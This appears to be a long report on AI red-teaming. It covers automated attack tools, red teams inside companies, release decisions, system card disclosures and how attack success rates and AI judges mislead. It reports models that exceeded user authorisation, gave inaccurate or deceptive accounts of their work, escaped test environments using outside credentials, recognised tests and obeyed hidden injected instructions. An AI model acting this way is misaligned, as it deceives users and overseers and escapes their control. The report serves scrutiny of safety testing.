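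According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red sends a prompt, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt, dropping approaches that fail and developing those that work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and called GPT-5.6 its most robust release yet.

The evidence for these benefits comes mostly from OpenAI. The company tried some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks on two of its models. It says that more than 90% worked against GPT-5, from August 2025, and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement, but GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so the comparison shows less about how well it would resist an attacker that uses different methods. A success rate anywhere near 23% is also too high for an assistant that reads thousands of emails.

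OpenAI also repeated a 2025 experiment in which people had searched for weaknesses in an earlier version of GPT-5. It reports that GPT-Red was better at finding effective attacks than the human testers. In another test, GPT-Red made a vending-machine agent built by Andon Labs, an outside company, change its prices and cancel a customer's order. This is somewhat better evidence because the target was not an OpenAI product, but OpenAI still ran the test.

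OpenAI's researchers said GPT-Red had found a type of attack they had never seen before. After MIT Technology Review published its story, a team unconnected to OpenAI said it had developed a very similar attack at around the same time, in a contest OpenAI had launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the attack before the other team first wrote about it, and has updated its paper to acknowledge the parallel work.

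OpenAI admits that GPT-Red, its tool for attacking AI models, is weak at attacks that develop over a conversation, which people find easy, and at attacks that use images. The company still employs human red-teamers, and sometimes takes an attack that a person found and uses GPT-Red to generate every variation. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, called the results very promising but expected human expertise to stay important. OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, which is a sensible precaution but means that nobody outside the company can repeat the tests.

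### Scoring, fixing and testing again

After an attack, OpenAI's testers usually record what they typed, what the model produced, the type of problem and how serious they think it is, and they may explain their rating. Someone at OpenAI then has to compare each example with the company's policies. Ahmad and colleagues call this a key challenge, because the policies may not cover what the testers found.

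Suppose a tester notices that the email assistant will summarise everything a customer's colleagues have written about their health. The tester thinks this is a failure, but the company has no rule against it. The company can write a new rule, change the assistant's intended behaviour, or decide that nothing is wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it and outside testers may disagree about what is acceptable. When testers and a company disagree, the company decides what counts as a failure.

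If the company agrees there is a problem, it can try to fix it. For example, red-teamers working on DALL-E found a way around its defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 revealed gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' own. An automated classifier then checked whether, before DALL-E 3 drew anything, the system had refused or properly rewritten each unacceptable request.

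The company can easily repeat a test based on the original red-teamers' prompts after each change to the model, to check that old problems have not returned. But a good result is weak evidence of how the model handles kinds of attack those testers never tried. To learn whether a fix withstands a determined attacker, the company has to let people attack the model again, which takes time when the release date is close.

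Ahmad and colleagues warn that companies keep changing their models after release, so the findings of even a careful retest may no longer describe what customers use. They also say that exercises with human testers take a lot of time and money, which smaller developers may not have, and that a newly discovered attack can help criminals if it leaks.

### How red-teamers fare inside companies

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams, which have the staff and money to make them. One advantage is that the testers have no fixes of their own to defend. However, a finding is useful only if a product team, probably one with a deadline, takes it seriously.

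*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines what happens when product teams do not want to hear red-teamers' findings. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Some worked for technology companies and others for outside testing firms, universities or government projects. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

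Eleven participants described testing that started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. A serious finding at that stage can mean expensive rebuilding and a missed launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders, or "blue team", win. Another, working on a weather prediction product, found a basic design flaw that the defenders could not repair. Managers were at first amused by the fake weather disasters his team produced and thought they might be good publicity, but then became furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

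Other companies avoided such scenes by narrowing the task. A tester at a social media platform checked a bot's comments against a list of keywords, and the team discussed nothing beyond the list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company did not want to be the least compliant firm in the industry but was happy to be the second least, since regulators would then focus on another firm.

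The red teams were often junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies gave no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or sexual material. One participant described managers gradually moving the work on AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained or left. OpenAI's white paper lists harm to testers among the risks of red-teaming and calls for mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

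A participant said that testers who work closely with developers tend to become less creative, because they know how their colleagues trained the model and look for the bugs that this knowledge suggests. This is a fair argument for bringing in outsiders, although outsiders who know nothing about a system will waste time on things the developers could have quickly explained.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited many participants through other participants. Several worked on fashion or teaching apps rather than the most advanced models. One thought that companies such as Microsoft and Baidu could afford to take security more seriously than smaller rivals. The interviews therefore cannot show how common these pressures are, or whether they exist at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But the basic conflict does not depend on the country or the size of the firm. A late finding is bad news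 for somebody who has promised to launch a product, and that person is often more senior than the tester. Ren and colleagues want companies to red-team throughout development, when changing the design is cheaper, which would probably help more than urging managers to be braver.

### Who can delay a release?

OpenAI has published an outline of who decides whether to deploy a model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, oversees OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in April 2025 that the group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee then provides "oversight of these decisions", according to the framework.

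OpenAI's advisory group cannot stop a release by itself, but the company's leadership can. The framework limits what leaders may approve. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it promises to sufficiently reduce the risks during development as well. However, the leaders who judge whether the reduction is sufficient also run the business.

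OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes more checkpoints. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI introduced stronger safeguards after July 2026, when, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, two of its models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The company also has teams of its strongest models constantly trying to break out of the closed systems in which it trains new ones. Red-teaming therefore extends beyond products to the systems used to develop them, and earlier checks should make it easier to act on a bad result.

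The November description is looser about who does the reviewing. It says that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, while the 2025 text says that the group reviews the reports. This could be careless drafting in a blog post, but someone trying to hold OpenAI to its procedure would want to know which version is right.

Microsoft's red team has a narrower role. It works with the company's Office of Responsible AI to define harmful content, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not describe approving or blocking products as part of its task. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored leave major decisions to the company's discretion.

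### April 2025: weaker rules and less time?

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the new version let OpenAI change its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, and linked the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune described the new exception as applying even to "critical risk". Experts disagreed about the changes, and some praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing the revised framework.

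The exception matters to red-teamers because it can make their findings less decisive. Under the old rule, as Fortune described it, evidence that a model was above medium risk should have been enough to block its release. Leaders can now weigh that evidence against what a competitor is already selling. This has some logic, since holding back a model protects fewer people if an equally dangerous one is already available. But two companies that both reason this way can keep lowering their standards in response to each other, even though neither has made its product safer.

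The press reported in the same month that OpenAI had also cut the time it allowed for safety testing. OpenAI denied that it had compromised on safety. A shorter schedule does not have to make tests worse, because a company that has automated its routine checks can repeat overnight what used to take a team a week. But it is likely to remove open-ended work first, because a virologist, or a tester who needs two weeks to learn how a model behaves, cannot speed up in the same way.

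Outsiders cannot easily judge how thorough a red-teaming exercise was, because they would need to know how many people worked on it and for how many days, which version of the model they tested, and how much of the work once done by people is now automated. None of the voluntary commitments sets a minimum for any of these, so OpenAI could have halved its testing time without breaking them.

### September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra

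On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October as part of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But the model did not reliably stay within what a user had authorised, or explain clearly what work it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave an inaccurate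 account of its actions, and it tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks.

Exceeding instructions and describing its work inaccurately are serious faults in a model meant to work with little supervision. If a customer asks the email assistant to find an invoice and it also pays the bill without permission, the customer depends on the assistant's report to discover the mistake. If that report is inaccurate, the customer may not discover it.

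The decision is good evidence that internal tests can stop an important release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that red-teamers have that power. The problems were in how the model behaved on its own, and neither Rai nor NDTV Profit says whether a red team or some other kind of test found them. Both quote the head of safety systems but name no group that made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have made a recommendation that leaders accepted, as the framework describes, or the leaders may have decided for themselves.

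The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI had spent the summer disclosing incidents in which its models did things they should not have done, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had just endorsed a call for slower development, so releasing a model with known problems of the same kind would have been awkward. OpenAI had also added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its range the week before and said more were coming, which made giving up one launch easier than it would have been for a company with nothing else to sell.

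In its November post, OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards, which sounds more like a delay than the cancellation several headlines reported. If OpenAI releases the model later, the useful comparison will be between the model's results on the tests it failed in September and its results on those it passes before release.

### Should red teams report to the board?

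A company can protect a finding from the people it inconveniences by reporting it to their superiors. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes this for a related exercise, in which a red team challenges the assumptions behind a company's AI strategy. For example, a business planning to replace its call centre with chatbots might assume that customers will accept them and that the supplier will not double its prices.

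Under Janssen's plan, an independent committee of the board commissions the exercise and records its scope in the minutes, so that the executive behind the strategy cannot narrow it later. The red team gets access to the relevant documents and can report any refusal as a finding. Managers may correct factual errors but may not delete, soften or rewrite anything else. The team presents its findings directly to the committee, and management's response stays separate. Nobody on the team has a financial interest in whether the strategy goes ahead.

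Janssen says his design still needs trials in real boardrooms, and he does not claim to have shown that it works. He is its only author and published it through his own firm. The proposal also leaves the testing of models to technical teams. Applying it to those teams extends his idea, but the extension is quite a natural one, because the weather-product testers in Ren and colleagues' study needed this protection from managers who could tell them to stop.

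An AI model can produce hundreds of minor failures in a week, and a board committee should not spend its time on each one. Developers need most findings immediately to start repairs. The committee would do better to receive the serious unresolved findings, written up by the red team, and a list of anything the team asked to test but could not. It would also need someone who understands the subject well enough to tell when management's reassurances are nonsense.

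Under the White House accord of September 2026, a board committee receives reports from a company's internal teams and outside assessors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already oversees release decisions. Either committee can form its own judgment only if it sees what the testers wrote, not just what executives tell it about the findings. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2024, concluded that red-teaming needs thresholds set by people outside the company and ways of holding someone accountable for the risks it discovers.

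## What do companies' public reports say about their red-teaming, and what do they leave out?

A company's managers see its red-teamers' findings first, and the public learns only what the company decides to publish, usually in a system card. The best disclosures of late 2026 give dates, safeguard settings and a failure that the developer had to fix before release. Others are so general that no test result could contradict them, and the same company can publish both kinds within a few weeks.

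### The newest cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI published it on November 17, the day it released Astra. The card deals with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and for each, OpenAI separates the tests behind its danger rating from "additional informational assessments". When a long card lacks that separation, readers have to guess which of several dozen results affected the rating.

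OpenAI also discloses some problems that it would have cut if the card were purely an advertisement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and that it then changed which high-risk requests they refuse. He thinks this solved only part of the problem. OpenAI also reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

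Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and organisations have to apply for direct access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside organisations that tested the model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do.

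Google describes Gemini 4 Argon in two documents, a model card of 14 pages and a safety report of 217, according to thezvi, who approves of the split in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Most customers will read only the model card. The safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has separate sections on safeguards, on how Google tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and on independent testing.

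Meta had published less when it launched its newest model, Muse Wonder, which it announced on October 12 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, 2026). A model card listed areas of risk, but Meta said the full safety report would follow "soon" (Pogorelec, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, 2026).

### A failure that outsiders can follow

The clearest public account of a recent red-teaming exercise comes from a tester, not a developer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before its release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives the whole timetable. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. On November 6, OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates. SecureBio sent its final report on November 13, and the model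 went on sale on November 17.

OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added separate classifiers to catch anything dangerous that got through. SecureBio tested the model with both protections, with the biological classifiers switched off, and with neither protection.

One of SecureBio's benchmarks consists of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. An early variant of the model rarely refused these requests with the classifiers off, although earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the benchmark. Every variant had always refused when all the production safeguards were on.

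Within the same fortnight, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra refused all requests with its classifiers on, but had largely stopped refusing without them. Any request the classifiers missed would probably have received an answer. SecureBio would not have found this fault if it had tested only the finished product, so a card should specify which safeguards were on during each test.

The retest used the same benchmark, so it shows only that OpenAI fixed this particular fault. Still, a reader can follow the failure from discovery to repair, which was impossible for most of the older exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined.

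### Three disclosures compared

The table compares three tests of recent models, as described by SecureBio and Help Net Security. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) describes the Google test, which covers Carbon, a newer model than Argon. "Not stated" means the account omits the detail, though the company may give it elsewhere.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon |
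|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Help with evading biosecurity screening | Breaking out of a closed test environment | Obeying hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads |
| Who tested | SecureBio | Anthropic | Not stated; Gray Swan supplied the benchmark |
| Number of testers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amount of testing | 18 days from first access to final report | More than 1,800 scenarios | Not stated |
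| Dates | October 26 to November 13, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Version | Early variants, then launch candidates | Not stated beyond the model's name | Not stated beyond the model's name |
| Safeguards | On, partly off and fully off | Environment deliberately weakened | Not stated |
| What counted as a failure | Not refusing | Using credentials or files from outside the environment | Giving in to an attack |
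| Failures | An early variant rarely refused | 3.1% of scenarios | None |
| Fix retested | Yes, and the model refused every request | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's test is more informative than its short column suggests. The model had a strong reason to escape because most of the scenarios were impossible to solve otherwise. Help Net Security also reports that, among older models, Mythos 5.1 used outside files or credentials in 21% of scenarios and Mythos 5 did so in 39%. Because the number of scenarios is known, a reader can work out that 3.1% means at least 55 escapes.

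### Which version did the testers see?

Outsiders often test a model that differs from the one customers receive. thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model that became Mythos 5.2, and that this version was better at AI research than the released one. If the stronger version falls short of a threshold for dangerous abilities, the released one probably does too. Such a test is less reassuring about behaviour, because further training can change how readily a model refuses or how honestly it reports its work.

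Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 briefly describes testing by a small set of independent groups. Google gave them black-box access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". The groups chose their own methods, and their subjects included cybersecurity and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

The passage also states that the groups did not test the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any changes Google made after the preview had no outside check. They did not test the cheaper, faster Flash models either. Google explained that its programme concentrated on the most capable models. That is a sensible use of limited time if the main worry is a dangerous new ability, but it makes less sense for jailbreaks, because a cheap model that answers harmful questions is a problem even if a more capable one exists.

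The passage also leaves out exactly how long the testing took. "A number of weeks" could mean two or ten, and because some groups worked full-time and others part-time, even an exact number of weeks would not give the hours. The passage does not name the groups either, so readers can't ask them whether they had enough time.

The most useful sentence in the passage is Google's admission that nobody outside the company had tested the final version of Gemini 2.5. Google deserves some credit for including this, because the company could have written only that independent experts had tested the model, which would have been true and sounded better.

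The Argon report gives outside testing much more space. It has one section on independent external safety testing in general, another on work with other third parties, and a third in the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That chapter also includes Google's own assessment of whether the model reached a "critical capability level", its term for a dangerous threshold, and covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and whether it deliberately did badly.

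Google's report on Argon is longer, but parts of it are still unclear. thezvi complains that he often could not tell what its scores meant. He also accuses Google of choosing comparisons so that Argon always wins, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others. He considers the results on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) the clearest example. To judge whether Argon is safer than its predecessor, readers need comparisons with the same model on every measure.

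The Argon report raises a question similar to the earlier one about Flash, because outside tests of Argon do not show how Google's two later models behave. Google introduced Carbon first and then Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper Gemini 4 model described in *Grok Is a Straight Shooter* (Anirban, 2026).

### Vague sentences and precise ones

The vaguest sentence in these documents is probably the one in Argon's model card where Google writes that its red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google doesn't specify there what the thresholds were or how close the model came to missing them. The wording could describe a model that resisted 99% of attacks, or one that resisted 60% if Google had set the threshold that low. thezvi remarks that the wording does not make him feel great.

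Anthropic has a milder example. On September 1, it wrote in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that testing by METR had produced findings "consistent with" its own assessment of AI research abilities. Three weeks later, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 used nearly the same sentence but referred only to "external testing", which gives readers no organisation to look up. "Consistent with" is also vague, because it could describe a thorough investigation that reached the same conclusion as Anthropic or a brief one that was too weak to contradict it.

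OpenAI is most specific about attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that an automated red team succeeded in an average of 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with its updated safeguards. Because both the model and the safeguards changed, readers can't tell from these figures which change helped more. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra's safety, by contrast, OpenAI says that the model responds "more safely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some of them from human red-teamers, and refers readers to the full card for more.

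Some figures are percentage reductions with no starting number. Google said in Help Net Security that alerts about serious unwanted behaviour fell by almost 80% when its own teams used Carbon instead of Argon for coding. That could mean a fall from 1,000 alerts a week to about 200, or from ten to about two. Google's 26% reduction in actions beyond the scope of a task also lacks a starting number. Its result for hidden instructions is easier to use because it gives both rates, with 0.7% of attacks succeeding against Argon and none against Carbon.

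Companies can also give precise figures for convenience while staying vague about safety. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. On whether the safeguards still stop attacks, the article relays only Anthropic's assurance that they are as robust as before. Fewer blocks are welcome if the filter is rejecting fewer harmless questions, but readers need the attack results for both versions to know whether it is also catching fewer dangerous ones.

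The Opus 5.5 card is better in this respect. Anthropic discloses that, when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models it compared. It also says it ran these tests without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have. Quoting the first result without this detail makes the product sound worse than it is. But if a company published only results with every safeguard on, readers couldn't tell how much the product's safety depends on those safeguards.

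In recent cards, companies also acknowledge a weakness in the tests themselves, which is that models may recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI reports more signs of the same awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A good result is less reassuring if the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, and readers would not know about this problem unless the company disclosed it.

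### Late, partial and missing cards

A card is most useful when it is published with the model, but in 2025 several companies released models without one. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published a card on August 20. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model.

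OpenAI's explanation depends on the definition of "frontier", which also limits most of the voluntary commitments. Google had called its early release experimental. Neither label matters much to customers, who could use the models either way. The companies may well have finished their safety tests before these releases and only been late in writing them up. But until they publish the cards, outsiders have to trust them on this, during the period when journalists and customers are paying most attention.

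Gaps in reporting continued in 2026. OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, though a customer could easily have assumed that it applied to both. In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder before its full safety report was ready. A short model card at release may be enough for someone choosing a writing assistant, but it is less adequate for someone deciding whether to let an agent spend money.

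Companies can also change a system card after people have read it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, with sections on outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. On September 9 it revised the card, and the change log records a new warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anyone who read the card only in its first six days missed this important warning. The change log shows when OpenAI added it. If a company revises a card without a change log, readers can't tell from the new version what the card claimed on the day of release.

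### Reports that cover more than one model

Some disclosures cover a whole company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, examines the danger that its models might act against people's wishes, including when its own staff use them, and includes notes on unreleased models. System cards usually come out with a product, so readers learn little from them about models that stay inside the company. The report's section on its limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is an interesting experiment but hardly an independent opinion.

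In its next model card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". It cited the August report and attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Microsoft's annual report on responsible AI describes its red-teaming across many products. A report like this is useful for learning how a company organises the work, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular product passed.

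Companies can also report under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched the reporting system in February 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first to take part. Participants answer the same questions, including one about how they test a system before it leaves development, which makes their procedures easier to compare. But the answers describe an organisation's general practice, so they cannot replace test results for each model.

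Companies with publicly traded shares also have to tell investors about significant risks, and a false statement to investors can have legal consequences that a vague system card may not. Microsoft, for example, warns in its annual filing that problems with its AI could damage its reputation or expose it to legal claims. Lawyers write these passages to protect the company from later claims that it failed to warn investors. The passages are useful evidence of what worries a company, but they leave out how many red-teamers it employed and what they found.

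### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

In August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. The first version concentrates on benchmarks and does not cover every kind of red-teaming, but many of its questions apply just as well to tests in which an expert attacks a model by hand.

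The standard asks for six kinds of information:

1. What danger the test is meant to measure, with an example question.
2. How many questions it contains, and how people or programs graded the answers.
3. Which exact version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and what it did to get the best performance.
4. How well the model did, over how many runs, and how uncertain the result is.
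5. How well people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison.
6. How the developer interpreted the result, and what result would have changed its mind.

The third item would have revealed the differences between METR's version of Mythos and the released one, and between GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its classifiers. The last item is probably the hardest to satisfy. STREAM also calls for companies to report how long staff had to interpret the results and whether they disagreed, which few companies would want to publish.

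A test that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.2 shows why the last item matters. Participants used the model on difficult scientific scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to the model's card, as quoted by thezvi, 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But no submission has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which ideas were new.

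Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. thezvi agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have changed the conclusion. If Anthropic had written beforehand that a feasibility score of 6 would cross the threshold, readers could check the conclusion against the result. Without that, they can't tell whether 15 days is far below the threshold or just under it. Each new model can do slightly better than the last, and each improvement can seem too small to matter.

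STREAM's weakness is that it judges how well a company describes a test, not how good the test is. A developer could thoroughly document a useless benchmark, though a good description would at least let a biologist notice the problem. The standard comes with a three-page template, so companies cannot easily object that it is too much work to follow, particularly a company whose report already runs to 217 pages.

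### What companies have good reason to withhold

One of companies' two serious arguments for secrecy is that a full record of successful attacks would help the next attacker. The 2023 White House commitments allowed for this risk, and Anthropic now lists the scope of its redactions among its policy changes.

The other argument for secrecy is commercial. A test transcript can include the model's hidden reasoning, and OpenAI explains in its post on distillation that rivals can use such reasoning to train copies that lack the original model's safeguards. Publishing it could harm both OpenAI's business and safety, so OpenAI has a fair reason to keep the transcripts private. A company might also want to protect an attack method that it spent a year developing.

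These arguments justify withholding prompts, transcripts, scientific details and some methods, but they do not justify leaving out how many people tested a model, for how many hours and on what dates, which version they tested, which safeguards were on, or whether anyone repeated the test after a fix. In a few paragraphs, SecureBio published its test dates, the safeguard settings and the failure it found, without including anything that would help someone make a weapon or copy GPT-6.2 Astra.

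It is less clear whether companies should publish some details. Individual testers may want to stay anonymous, particularly if they work on weapons or extremism, but a company can name an organisation without naming its staff. Publishing the success rate of attacks may attract criminals to a weak product, so a company could reasonably wait until it has fixed the weakness. Testing dates might reveal a launch plan, but the plan is no longer secret once the product launches.

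Embarrassment may be the simplest explanation for phrases such as "a number of weeks". A sentence like "Three people tested the final version for four days" would tell a criminal nothing useful and a competitor very little, but it would make customers ask why there were only three testers.

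## What do red-teaming numbers prove about a model?

Even if a company reports who ran the tests, when, on which model version and with which safeguard settings, readers still have to work out what the result means. A product that a patient attacker would probably break within a few hundred tries could still produce a result that sounds reassuring, such as "attacks succeeded 2% of the time" or "no attack succeeded in 520 attempts".

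### What an attack success rate counts

If 20 of 1,000 attack attempts produce an output judged harmful, the attack success rate is 2%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this rate reflects more than the model. It also depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the test imitates and how testers choose what to try, so it can change while the model stays the same.

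The choice of requests alone can distort the success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 "harmful" requests that another research team had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. For the ten requests about political activities, the other team had reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and her co-authors, who all work at Microsoft, thought that only one of the ten clearly broke OpenAI's policy if the model answered it, and considered seven borderline and two harmless. A company could instead make its model look safer than it is by testing only crude requests that any modern model refuses.

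They also point out that many published rates measure the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed. Testers trying to get instructions for a phishing website, for example, may make fifty attempts and record one success if any of them works. The resulting rate can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

### Fifty tries at 2%

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the result of one try does not affect the others. The chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2%, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

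If an email assistant obeys hidden instructions in only 2% of hostile messages, someone who sends it 50 such messages is still more likely than not to take control of it at least once.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.7% | 0.7% | 7% | 30% | 97% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |

The middle row matches the rate that Google reported for hidden instructions against Gemini 4 Argon, if that figure describes single tries.

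Real attacks only roughly follow the formula. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating a refused prompt fifty times won't help, and a company may close the attacker's account after ten tries. But people learn from their failures, so their fiftieth try may be much better than their first.

An average can also hide differences between requests. Two models, each tested on 100 harmful requests, could both have an average success rate of 2% per try. If every request has a 2% chance of working on the first model, an attacker who tries each one 50 times will succeed with about 64 of them. If two requests always work on the second model and the other 98 never do, the same attacker will succeed with two. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in Meta's Llama 2. When they made its answers more random, the single-try success rate mostly stayed near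 20%, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose.

Researchers have drawn doubtful conclusions by ignoring how many tries each attack got. In one published comparison, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31% against the same model, but the new method chose the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older one got a single answer. An attack that works only 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each and got at least one answer judged a success for 83% of them. The best of 17 specially designed jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeated tries may explain much of what looked like sophisticated attack design.

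### What the judge gets wrong

Large tests produce more answers than people can read, so another AI model often judges which attacks succeeded. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested its judge on answers to harmless requests, where any "successful attack" had to be a mistake. The judge reported success for 61% to 70% of them. On harmful requests, its score was almost exactly the share of answers that were not refusals. Because the judge was detecting whether the model had refused rather than whether the answer was dangerous, the researchers did not publish an attack success rate.

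A judge can also make a model look safer than it is. The same researchers sent encoded requests, and a second judge counted it as a refusal when the model only repeated the code back. Six of the defects they list made the model look safer. They warn that "No attack succeeded is what a broken safety evaluation returns by default". An unexpectedly high failure rate usually makes someone check the software, but a clean result may not.

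Even a judge that makes the same number of mistakes on two models can make one look worse. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks truly succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Its mistakes are of different kinds:

| For every 100 attacks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that truly succeed | 50 | 50 |
| True successes the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
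| Failed attacks the judge wrongly counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 |
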